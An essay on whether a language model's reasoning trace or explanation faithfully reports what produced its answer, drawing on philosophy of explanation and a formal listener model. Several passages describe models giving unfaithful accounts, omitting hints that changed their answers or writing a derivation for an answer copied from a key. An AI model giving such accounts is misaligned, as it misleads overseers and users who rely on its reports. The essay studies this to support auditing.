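# Explaining and Reasoning as Separate Tasks in Judging Language-Model Outputs

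## What is asked when someone asks why a model gave an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers feed a network of simple connected units a very large body of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody writes the rules by hand, and the finished program contains a great many numbers but no list of reasons that a person could look up. This matters when people use models to help them make decisions. In fact-checking, for example, users want to know how a model derived its answer because they have to judge how far to rely on it (Sun, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

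People mostly get accounts of a model's answer as more text from the same model, written before or after the answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A post-hoc explanation is an account that the model or another tool produces after the answer is fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of each, using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One system answers "sugar cube" immediately and then fits each line to that answer (a sugar cube is white, but it looks dark in a cup of coffee). A reasoning system first goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "a coffee bean".

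The difference in order has a simple formal statement. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $t$ for the trace. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, gives the trace-first order as

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t),$$

so that the model samples a trace from the question and then samples an answer from the question and the trace together. In the order that Sun calls predict-then-explain, the model samples $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$ and afterwards samples an explanation $z$ from $p(z \mid x, y)$. Here $z$ cannot have influenced $y$, which was there first. A trace can have influenced the answer, but the formula does not guarantee that it did. If $p(y \mid x, t)$ is the same whatever $t$ contains, the trace is idle text that happens to stand in front.

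The word "reasoning" also has two senses. In current technical usage, it means little more than intermediate text before an answer, according to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026). *Strategic Polysemy* also points out that an influential paper on chain-of-thought prompting left open whether the network was really reasoning. A trace may or may not contain reasoning in the older sense, which is judged by whether the conclusion follows.

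### Two questions behind one word

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may want reasons to believe the answer, or may want to know what led the model to it. Researchers have distinguished the two for decades, usually calling the first "justification" and the second "explanation". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cite Biran and McKeown's version, in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise says that a justification shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system made it. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) finds the distinction in XPLAIN, a program that Swartout described in 1983. In law, *Against Explainable Artificial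 Intelligence In Law* (2026) draws it too, arguing that a person who wants to contest a credit decision needs arguments to challenge, which an account of the system's internals does not supply.

The terms are not quite settled, since the 2019 review allows that a justification may itself be a kind of explanation. It is simpler to define each term by its purpose. An argument is a set of premises that someone offers to show that a conclusion is true. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, given so that someone understands. A person who asks "why?" could have in mind at least two explananda (things to be explained): a fact about the world or the model's choice of answer. An argument can explain the fact if it helps the person understand, but it does not necessarily explain the choice.

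Philosophers draw the same distinction when they study human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. Reducing child obesity is both a reason in favour of the tax and the minister's own reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity would still be a reason in favour of the tax, but it would not explain why she introduced it. Models may or may not have reasons as a minister does, but the comparison requires only that what supports an output is sometimes, though not always, what produced it.

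In practice, the question "why did the model give this answer?" is too vague to work with. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, looked at how researchers collect explanations from people for use in datasets, and found that they had to replace "why is this input assigned this label?" with narrower questions. For film reviews, one team asked annotators to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. Another asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to the other. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that until someone names the explanandum, the thing to be explained, no one can say what an account is supposed to be right about. An account that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms should get no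 credit for whichever of them later fits the data.

### A triangle and three people who ask about it

A school problem that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use shows how far one text can go. What is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm? A typical trace has six steps. The perimeter is the sum of the sides; the problem gives two of them, so the third, the hypotenuse, is still to find; Pythagoras's theorem relates the three by $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$; and the rest is arithmetic:

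$$c^2 = 5^2 + 12^2 = 25 + 144 = 169, \qquad c = \sqrt{169} = 13, \qquad 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.$$

The perimeter is 30 cm.

The derivation is both valid and sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. Suppose somebody starts instead from the premise that the third side is 15 cm and concludes that the perimeter is 32 cm. That argument is valid, because sides of 5, 12 and 15 cm add up to 32 cm, but it is unsound, because the third side is not 15 cm. Neither property depends on the reader, so a valid argument is as valid for a child who cannot follow it as for an examiner.

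Three people might read the six steps. One is a teacher who wants to check the working. Every step is there for her to confirm, so she needs nothing more.

A pupil who has never met Pythagoras's theorem stops following the text at the third step, where an equation appears without explanation, and the correct arithmetic afterwards doesn't help him. He might do better with a drawing that has a square on each side of the triangle, where the areas of the two smaller squares, 25 and 144, add up to 169, the area of the largest. He might even do better with a careful scale drawing and a ruler, which would prove nothing but would let him see that the long side is 13.

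An auditor, whose job is to find out how the model behaves, wants to know whether a false hint would change the answer. For the hint, Barez and colleagues propose a line in the prompt stating that 5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm. The auditor can't learn its effect from the derivation, which comes from a run without the hint. A trace from a run with the hint might not help much either, because the model may copy the false sum into its sixth step and answer 32 without mentioning where the sum came from. Experiments have found models omitting hints that changed their answers. The auditor needs to compare answers to the same problem with and without the hint, over enough runs to distinguish the hint's effect from random variation.

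The auditor is asking about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly reports what led the model to its answer. Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing this with a correct argument for the answer, which does not depend on how the model decided. The pupil lacks an explanation with audience fit, meaning one that suits the knowledge, question and purpose of the person it is for. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) treats the two demands as separate abilities. A good explainer needs an accurate causal model of what is being explained, and also needs to put it into words that suit the listener's goals and background. Researchers can write an intended audience into a prompt, as *ELI-Why* (2025) does when it asks for an answer to a "why" question for a reader with an elementary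 or high school education. Schooling is only a rough stand-in for audience, because the teacher and the auditor may have the same degree and still need different things.

The auditor asked whether one line in the prompt made a difference. This is a causal question at the level of content, and reasons that merely make sense of the answer 30 do not settle it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers an objection to giving her question so much room. It holds that people who complain that language models cannot explain themselves are confusing explanation with a report of the chain of activations inside the network. On this view, we normally want reasons that would make the answer make sense if they were true, and models can supply those. People have no access to the workings of their own brains either. This is right about the teacher and a fair warning against asking for too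 much, but the auditor did not ask for a chain of activations. Barez and colleagues do not demand a complete record of the computation either. For them, a faithful account identifies the factors that mattered causally and correctly describes how they affected the answer.

### Failing in one respect only

With small changes to the example, an output can fail one of these tests and pass the others.

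An explanation can be faithful and useful without being a valid argument. Suppose an engineer asks a model how it found the third side of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. The model replies that in a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 the longest side is one more than the middle one, so here it must be 12 + 1 = 13. Suppose also that tests confirm the model uses this rule. With legs of 6 and 8, for example, it answers 9 instead of 10. The explanation is then faithful, and it gives the engineer what she asked for in terms she can use. The argument is still invalid, even though its premise and conclusion are both true, because a pattern in one triangle does not have to hold in another.

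This case is a problem for part of Barez and colleagues' definition of a faithful trace. They list soundness among its four properties, meaning adherence to proper standards of reasoning, which is broader than the logician's sense. They then grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call the four properties jointly necessary. The concession seems to me the better of the two claims, or at least the one the engineer would keep, because a trace can accurately report bad reasoning.

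An explanation can fail in faithfulness alone. This happens if the prompt includes an answer key that gives 30, and the model copies that answer but writes the same six-step derivation as before. If the auditor changes the key to 32, the model's answer changes to 32, which shows that the 30 came from the key. The derivation of 30 is still valid, so a teacher who wanted a worked solution to check has one.

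The same six steps can fail in audience fit alone. This happens when the model does depend on them, as far as anyone can tell by altering them and checking whether the answer changes, but they are given to the pupil.

In practice, failures of reasoning and explanation often occur together. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but, some lines later, uses 13 when adding up the sides and reaches the correct perimeter. The steps do not support the conclusion, and they cannot fully explain how the model reached it.

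How much an unfaithful account matters depends on what the reader takes it to be. A model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explain it from textbook medicine. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers still find such an explanation useful because a doctor can check the diagnosis against it, but they add that it invites too much trust and may hide systematic errors. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing account that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful account may be the worst case there. The doctor can test the explanation as an argument for the diagnosis, but the judge is relying on the account as a report of how the model reached its prediction.

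### What readers say and what they can do

Unlike validity, audience fit varies with the reader, but it is not a matter of opinion. Whether an explanation fits a reader depends on facts about that reader, just as whether a key opens a door depends on the door.

There are two ways to find out whether an explanation suited the pupil. One is to use a subjective criterion, which consists of people's own judgments, such as his rating of its clarity from one to five. The other is to use an outcome test, which measures what people can do after reading the explanation. For example, he could be given a new triangle with legs of 8 cm and 15 cm to see whether he gets a third side of 17 cm and a perimeter of 40 cm. For the auditor, a suitable outcome test is to have her predict the model's answer when the hint is present. Researchers call an explanation's ability to support such predictions its simulatability.

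The two measures can give different results. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people had to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Some got useful explanations and others got empty ones. The two groups rated their explanations equally satisfying, but the group with useful explanations did significantly better on objective measures of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations of an AI's decisions were. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% correctness, 37% still did. Their accuracy at predicting the AI's decisions fell faster than their confidence that they understood it.

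Ratings still have value despite both results. If the question is whether the pupil found the text discouraging, his own word is the best evidence. Outcome tests also involve judgment, because somebody has to choose the task, and a task that does not match the reader's purpose measures the wrong thing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) addresses this by naming the task at the start and valuing an explanation by the improvement it makes possible on that task. It separates the most any agent could gain from the explanation, the part of that gain a person's existing decisions do not already capture, and the actual effect on people of providing it. All three depend on the task, and the last two also depend on the people, but none is measured by asking people for their opinions.

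### The claim

The claim under examination has three parts. First, working out an answer and explaining it are different tasks, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Second, judging explanations requires both subjective criteria and outcome tests, because what readers report is separate from what they can do after reading an explanation. Third, developers should build their tools accordingly, treating the explanation of an answer to a particular person as a separate task with its own checks.

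The triangle example has invented readers, so it shows only that the first part could be true. We would need data to know how often the tasks diverge for real models and readers. The third part needs even more evidence. Even if the tasks differ, one well-written trace might usually serve both well enough, and separate tools would then add work for little benefit.

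## The philosophical argument that explaining differs from arguing

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports an example from Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar's work on how people explain things in conversation: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." If the speaker thinks the hearer already believes that the water is hot, the sentence is an explanation, and it contrasts the hot water with the cold water there would have been without the heating. If the speaker thinks the hearer doubts that the water is hot, the same sentence is an argument, which will work best if the hearer already believes that the heating is on. Whether the sentence explains or argues depends only on what the speaker thinks the hearer believes.

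### Doubt and acceptance

Informal logic, the study of reasoning in everyday language, turns this into a general distinction. An argument supports a conclusion that is still in doubt, while an explanation accounts for something people already accept. In *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, a chapter first published in 1987, Govier (2018) describes this as a difference in direction. Certainty passes from the premises to the conclusion in an argument, but in an explanation it either stays where it is or passes from the accepted fact to the hypothesis that would account for it. She quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that a proof must start from premises people believe, because otherwise it can't convince them of the conclusion. An explanation can start from a hypothesis that nobody believes yet and make it more credible by accounting for the fact.

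English obscures the difference between explaining and arguing, since "because", "so" and "thus" are used for both. French has two common words for "because", *car* and *parce que*, and *A Plea For A Linguistic Distinction Between Explanation And Argument* (2014) uses them to describe the difference.

One text can be a good argument and a bad explanation. This is Govier's better evidence for the distinction, since a difference in what people already believe might not seem to matter much to someone judging the reasoning itself. She takes an example from Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science. Doctors are almost always right when they predict that a child will catch measles, and Doctor Smith predicts that Susan will catch it, so Susan probably will. This is a good reason to expect measles, but it doesn't explain them, because the prediction doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, fossil sea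 shells in Alberta are good evidence that a sea once covered the province, but shells there today can't explain why a sea existed millions of years ago.

A weak argument can also be a good explanation. Suppose someone argues that Smith's account of conditions in Cuba is biased because he sympathises with communism and Cuba is a communist state. This is a weak argument because it attacks Smith without examining his account. But if we already know the account is biased, his sympathies may well explain why.

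Govier was answering Stephen Thomas, a textbook author who wanted to drop the distinction and judge all reasoning by the same standards. Thomas had collected passages that seem to explain and argue at once, and Govier agrees with him about some of them. In 1971, for example, a commission on cable television wrote that the public could still shape the industry, partly because no massive vested interests had grown up around it yet. The lack of vested interests is both evidence that the public could still shape the industry and part of the reason it could. This overlap does not justify a single standard, because a passage that both explains and argues well meets two sets of conditions, and the measles argument meets only one of them.

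### Whose doubt counts

Dufour (2017), in *Argument or Explanation*, asks who decides whether a conclusion is in doubt. He is certain of Pythagoras's theorem, but his son thinks it too wonderful to be true. When he goes through the classical proof with the boy, his own certainty makes it an explanation, but his son's disbelief makes it an argument. Relying on what the speaker supposes about the hearer, as in the hot-water case, doesn't help much either. The speaker may be wrong, or a third person who openly disagrees may join the conversation, and then the speaker is explaining and arguing with the same words. If only the speaker's own certainty counts, then "skeptics argue, dogmatics explain", as Dufour puts it, and the distinction comes down to temperament.

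Some readers have no opinion about what a passage claims. Dufour read in a children's booklet that proteins in a crystal all face the same way and "therefore" send the same signal to a detector. He could see that the sentence gave a reason, but he had no opinion about either half of it and could not tell which kind of reason it was. He also points out that Thomas's hard cases all come from written documents, which reach readers whom the writer did not foresee and who usually cannot reply.

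Govier now accepts that where people neither agree nor disagree about a claim, or have barely considered it, the text may be neither an argument nor an explanation. But Dufour's cases are mainly a problem for people who want to classify texts as either arguments or explanations. Someone evaluating the proof can ask separately whether it gives the son a reason to believe the theorem and whether it helps the father understand why the theorem holds, and the answers may differ. Dufour himself thinks the contrast is worth teaching because it shows that people can use and interpret the same reasons in different ways.

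Two other objections to the test are stronger. Dufour, in *Argument and Explanation in Mathematics*, points out that a person can accept the conclusion of a proof and still find that the proof does not explain it, so acceptance alone does not turn an argument into an explanation. Gascón (2023), in *Tras la diferencia entre argumentación y explicación*, objects that people who justify an action and people who explain it both take for granted that somebody performed it. A justification has to show that the action was right, so doubt about whether it happened cannot distinguish justifying an action from explaining it.

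For many questions about decisions made with a model, the doubt-or-acceptance test does not show whether someone wants an argument or an explanation. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan does not doubt the refusal, and she may want to know either whether it was right or what led to it. The test is a useful rule of thumb for claims about the world, but it does not define explanation.

### Explanation as a kind of argument

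The best-known opposing view comes from the philosophy of science. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is itself a deductive argument. They called the sentences that account for the explanandum the explanans. A reply to Govier under her own title, *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* (2014), quotes their four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the explanans by experiment or observation. Finally, the explanans must be true. In symbols, an explanation has the form

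$$L_1, \dots, L_r,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E,$$

where the $L$s are laws, the $C$s are particular circumstances, $E$ is the explanandum and $\vdash$ means that what stands on the right follows from what stands on the left.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates the model with a heated gas. All gases expand when heated under constant pressure, someone heated this sample under constant pressure, and so it expanded. The explanation needs a law because not every true generalisation can explain its instances. If all the members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, that doesn't explain why any particular member is bald, since it is only a coincidence.

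For Hempel, a derivation of this kind lets us understand why something happened by showing that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected. He and Oppenheim recognized that the same derivation is a prediction if given before the event and an explanation if given afterwards. They called this difference pragmatic and held that the same four conditions apply to both. If they were right, a person checking a scientific explanation would not need to consider the listener, only whether the explanation was a sound argument, contained a law the derivation needed and had testable premises.

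Two counterexamples became famous. The first runs an explanation backwards. Let $h$ be the height of a flagpole, $s$ the length of its shadow on level ground and $\theta$ the angle of the sun above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines,

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta} \qquad\text{and equally}\qquad h = s\,\tan\theta.$$

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height explains why the shadow is that long. We can also use the same law to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length. That argument is just as valid and its premises are equally true, but hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

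The second counterexample is Salmon's. All males who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a male who takes them regularly; so John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound, its first premise arguably counts as a law by Hempel's standards, and the derivation needs that premise. The pills still have nothing to do with it. Salmon put the point in terms of probability:

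$$P(\text{pregnant} \mid \text{male, takes pills}) = P(\text{pregnant} \mid \text{male}) = 0.$$

Taking the pills makes no difference to the outcome among men, but it does among women. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

These cases refute the claim that the four conditions are sufficient. An argument can meet all of them and explain nothing, either because it runs from effect to cause or because it cites something that isn't a cause. The cases do not refute the weaker claim that every scientific explanation contains such an argument plus a further ingredient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher endorsed something like this weaker claim and looked for the ingredient in how good explanations unify many phenomena.

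To refute the weaker claim, a critic needs explanations that do not depend on a good argument. Michael Scriven's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, is a person who says that bumping the desk with his knee caused an inkwell to tip over. This seems to explain the spill without citing a law. Hempel answered that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects the two events. Paresis, a late complication of syphilis, is a harder case for him. Few people with syphilis develop it, but when one does, the syphilis explains it. Nobody could have argued beforehand from the syphilis that the patient would develop paresis, because the odds were against it. Hempel's model for statistical laws rules this explanation out because it requires the explanans to make the outcome highly probable. Govier uses the case against him but admits that the explanation seems weak and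 incomplete, and a defender of Hempel could say that it will stay incomplete until medicine finds out why only some patients develop paresis. A good argument is not sufficient for an explanation, but whether it is necessary is still open to dispute.

The counterexamples do not show that explanation needs an audience either. The shadow fails to explain the height of the pole to an expert or a child, because the shadow does not cause the height. Showing that explanation is an act of communication requires a separate argument.

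Suppose someone gives a model the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun and asks for the pole's height. The model multiplies and answers 10 metres. Its working is a good argument that the pole is 10 metres high, but it doesn't explain why the pole has that height. The pole is that high because whoever ordered it chose that height. If the model actually relied on this working, though, the working does explain why the model answered "10 metres".

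One more defence of the 2014 reply to Govier is that arguing and explaining might yield the same product, reasons linked to a conclusion, even though everyone agrees that they are different acts. A logician could then evaluate that product without asking what anyone was doing with it. This works for judging whether the conclusion follows. But the backward flagpole derivation succeeds as an argument and fails as an explanation, so we have to know which use is intended before we can judge whether it is any good. It makes little difference to the evaluation whether we call these two products or one product with two uses.

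### Explanation as an answer to someone's question

Bas van Fraassen brought the questioner into the theory. On the account he gave in *The Scientific Image* (1980), an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, lists them as a fact to explain, a class of alternatives to contrast it with, and a relevance relation, which fixes what sort of information will count. We can write this as

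$$Q = \langle P_k,\, X,\, R \rangle, \qquad X = \{P_1, \dots, P_k, \dots, P_n\}.$$

An answer takes the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". Here $P_k$ and $A$ are true, the other members of $X$ are false, and $A$ stands in the relation $R$ to $P_k$ and $X$.

Wayne's example is the question "Why is this aluminium conductor warped?" An engineer comparing it with a copper conductor that stayed straight under the same heat wants to know how the two metals differ. A colleague who saw the aluminium one straight yesterday wants to know that it has been hot since then. They are asking different questions in the same words. A full derivation of the warping from the physics of aluminium would contain material for both answers, but neither person would learn from it which part mattered to their question.

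Van Fraassen puts no limits on $R$, so if the questioner regards the position of the stars as relevant, astrology explains why the conductor warped. Wayne objects that a theory this permissive cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and that it readmits the backward flagpole explanation. Van Fraassen accepted the second consequence in the right context. He argued that the length of a tower's shadow does explain the tower's height in a story where the owner chose the height so that the shadow would fall on a particular spot. One can reply that the owner's plan, which came before the tower, explains the height.

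Some limit on relevance is therefore necessary. One proposal, which Wayne associates with James Woodward, lets people's interests determine only the question, so once the fact and the alternatives are fixed, there is only one correct explanation. Wayne would allow a little more variation. He thinks a scientific community's other aims, such as prediction or intervention, can legitimately affect what it counts as an explanation, so two communities with the same theory may have different standards. Woodward's stricter version is enough here, because the teacher and the auditor who read the triangle derivation had different questions about it, and even a perfect answer to the teacher's question would not answer the auditor's.

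Other philosophers have tied explanation to its audience more closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes ordinary language philosophy as a tradition that studies how explanations answer questions and further understanding between two people. Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) gives the most developed theory of this kind. Achinstein defines explaining as saying something with the intention of making a thing understandable, by getting the audience to know that what was said correctly answers the question. Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* (2016) requires an explanation to depict what in the world is responsible for the fact and to be able to create understanding in its audience. She complains that most philosophical accounts ignore the second requirement or treat it as an afterthought.

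Michael Strevens thinks that communication is peripheral to explanation. In his book *Depth* (2008), he distinguishes explanation as a set of explanatory facts from explanation as the act of communicating them, and he gives priority to the facts. This objection is serious because the facts that made the conductor warp existed before anybody asked about them, and an explanation in a lost notebook seems to be an explanation even if nobody ever reads it. The flagpole example also supports his view, because the missing element in the backward derivation was a cause.

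Part of this disagreement is about what the word "explanation" should mean. Even if we use it as Strevens does, people who ask why still need someone to tell them something. The facts do not determine what that should be, because the causes of any event go back further than anyone could recite, so someone has to select a few of them for the person who asked. When we evaluate a model's explanation, we are evaluating a text that somebody received, which is an explanation in the sense Strevens treats as secondary. He is right, however, that pleasing the audience cannot make up for getting the causes wrong, and a communicative account without Potochnik's first requirement would be open to this objection.

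### The norms of conversation

Miller summarises an account by the psychologist Denis Hilton that divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, which Hilton called diagnosis, and then presents the result to somebody. Hilton noted that "to explain" is a verb with three places: someone explains something to someone. He argued that the second stage is a conversation and follows the rules the philosopher Paul Grice described for cooperative conversation.

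Grice grouped these rules into four maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly.

A valid argument can break any of these maxims. For example, a guest washes her hands and asks her host why the water is hot. The host, who knows that the central heating is on, could break the maxim of quality by answering that every house in the street stands on a hot spring, that any house on a hot spring has hot water, and that his house is in the street. It follows that his house has hot water, which is true, but he knows that there are no springs.

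A host who tells a guest "The water is hot, therefore the water is hot" breaks the maxim of quantity. The argument is valid, because its premise and conclusion are the same, and it is sound, because the water in this house is hot, but the guest learns nothing from it. The host could also break the maxim by saying too much, such as forty correct lines on how gas burns.

He would breach relation by telling her that the thermometer on the tank is accurate and reads 60 °C, and that water at 60 °C is hot. This would be a good answer to a guest who doubted that the water was hot, but this guest has already felt that it is.

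Finally, he could offend against manner by saying: "It is not the case that the heating is on and the water is not hot. It is not the case that the heating is not on. So the water is hot." With $H$ for "the heating is on" and $W$ for "the water is hot", this is

$$\neg(H \wedge \neg W),\; \neg\neg H \;\vdash\; W.$$

In classical logic these premises are equivalent to "if the heating is on, the water is hot" and "the heating is on", which the guest would have understood at once.

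Only the hot-spring answer is also a bad argument by the logician's standards, because it is unsound. The other three are sound, so soundness doesn't ensure that an answer satisfies the maxims of relation, manner and quantity. The host could have satisfied all four maxims by saying "The heating's on", which isn't a complete argument and leaves the guest to supply the rest.

Adding a true premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, but adding a true statement can make an explanation worse. In an experiment that Miller describes, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also received irrelevant facts about him, and their predictions were less extreme, with higher grades for the David who studied little and lower grades for the one who studied a lot. Tetlock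 and Boettger thought that people had assumed the extra facts mattered because someone had chosen to mention them. A further study supports this interpretation, because the effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the information was randomly selected.

Evidence also suggests that people adjust their explanations to the listener without being told to. Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants then had to explain the assault to a partner. They were told that the partner already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick a cause they thought the partner had not heard of.

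Both experiments concern people talking to people. They support Hilton's claim about what listeners expect, but they don't show that a model trained on human text will meet those expectations. Researchers have since used Grice's maxims to test models' explanations, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives the communicative view a mathematical form.

### If reasoning is social too

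Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory of reasoning also challenges the distinction. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people produce arguments that persuade others and evaluate the arguments others give them. This would explain why people are much better at finding reasons for their own side than against it, and why groups often solve logical puzzles that most of their members fail alone. But if reasoning is itself a tool for dealing with other people, it seems odd to separate explaining from it on the grounds that explaining is communication.

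Mercier and Sperber's theory is about what the ability to reason is for, which is separate from the standard for judging the arguments it produces. Even if someone invents an argument to win a quarrel, whether its conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who wins. Their theory seems to need such a standard, since listeners would gain little from evaluating arguments if they could not tell a good one from one that merely persuaded them.

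Still, the objection shows that the contrast needs careful wording, because arguing with somebody is also communication. Nozick's remark that a proof must start from premises people already believe is a rule about audiences, since a speaker who argues validly from premises the listener rejects is unlikely to persuade them. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on the listener, but success at persuading or explaining does, so a model that derives its answers correctly may be bad at either.

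### What is left for experiment

A conceptual argument can show that meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another, because one clear counterexample is enough, even a hypothetical one. The case of John Jones and his pills shows that a sound argument can fail to explain its conclusion. But neither this example nor the triangle shows how often arguments meet one standard but not the other in practice, or whether readers notice when they do.

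Some evidence suggests that readers often would not notice the difference between an explanation and an argument. Gascón describes a study in which Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people what causes reoffending, unemployment and failure at school, and then how they knew. Only 39% gave genuine evidence on reoffending, 40% on unemployment and 48% on school failure. Most of the others told a plausible story about how the cause would work. One participant who blamed reoffending on a lack of support after prison, when asked to back this up, described how people without support might go astray. Sarah Brem and Lance Rips later found that people relied less on such stories when they had evidence available, but even then 42% of participants tried to use an explanation as an argument.

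Gascón concludes that explanations often persuade people of claims without providing evidence for them. A model's account of how its answer could be right might likewise persuade someone who needed to know whether it was right. Researchers have to test real model outputs on readers to find out how often this happens.

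## A formal model of how good an explanation is for a given listener

Potochnik's two requirements in *Scientific Explanation*, one about the world and one about the audience, rule out some explanations, but they don't help much in choosing between two that both name a real cause. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (*Noûs*, 2026), Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard compare such explanations by how much better the listener's decisions turn out once he has heard them.

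Their account uses the rational speech act framework, a family of probability models that cognitive scientists use to study conversation. These models turn Grice's maxims into calculations. A speaker chooses her words by predicting their effect on a listener, and the listener interprets them by considering why she chose them. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard add a meaning for "because" taken from theories of causation.

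### What the listener does not know

Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies, "I was just in Rome!" Three things could matter here: whether she was in Rome ($A$), whether it was sunny there ($B$) and whether she went to a tanning salon ($C$). Each variable is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it is false. Bob knows the rule for her tan, $E$:

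$$E = 1 \text{ exactly when } (A = 1 \text{ and } B = 1) \text{ or } C = 1.$$

A set of such rules is a structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}$. Unlike a list of correlations, it also determines what would happen if somebody changed one variable from outside and left the other rules alone. The context $u$ fixes whatever the rules leave open, here the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$, so a pair $(\mathcal{M}, u)$ is one complete causal situation. Bob's epistemic state $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of situations that fit what he knows, and $\mathrm{Prior}(\mathcal{M}, u)$ is the probability he gives to each.

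Bob can see the tan, so only five situations are possible:

| In Rome | Sunny in Rome | Tanning salon | Was being in Rome a cause of the tan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row depends on what counts as a cause, because the salon would have tanned Alice even if she had stayed at home. Philosophers have several theories of "actual causes" for such cases. The account works with any theory that counts both Rome and the salon as causes. Such a theory counts Rome because it would have made the difference if she had skipped the salon.

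The meaning of a "because" sentence is the set of situations in which it is true:

$$[\![\text{FACT because } X = x]\!] = \{(\mathcal{M}, u) \in \mathcal{K} : X = x \text{ is an actual cause of FACT in } (\mathcal{M}, u)\}.$$

A literal listener, $L0$, takes the message $m$ at face value. He discards the situations in which it is false and keeps the others in their old proportions:

$$P_{L0}(\mathcal{M}, u \mid m) \propto \mathrm{Prior}(\mathcal{M}, u) \cdot \mathbf{1}[m \text{ is true in } (\mathcal{M}, u)].$$

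The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If Bob thinks all five situations are equally likely, each starts with probability 1/5. "Because I was in Rome" leaves only the last two rows possible, with probability 1/2 each. The chance that it was sunny in Rome rises from 3/5 to 1, and the chance that Alice went to a salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2, though she mentioned neither the sun nor the salon. Part of this change comes from the word "because". If she had only said that she had been in Rome, the third row would also remain possible, and the chance of sun would be 2/3.

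The same answer can be useless to Bob if he starts with different knowledge. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, only the first and third rows are possible, and the answer is false in both. If he already knows that Alice was in Rome and that it was sunny, he learns nothing from the answer.

### What the listener has to decide

The account measures the value of what Bob learns using a decision problem, which consists of a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions and a reward $R(a, \mathcal{M}, u)$ for taking action $a$ when the true situation is $(\mathcal{M}, u)$.

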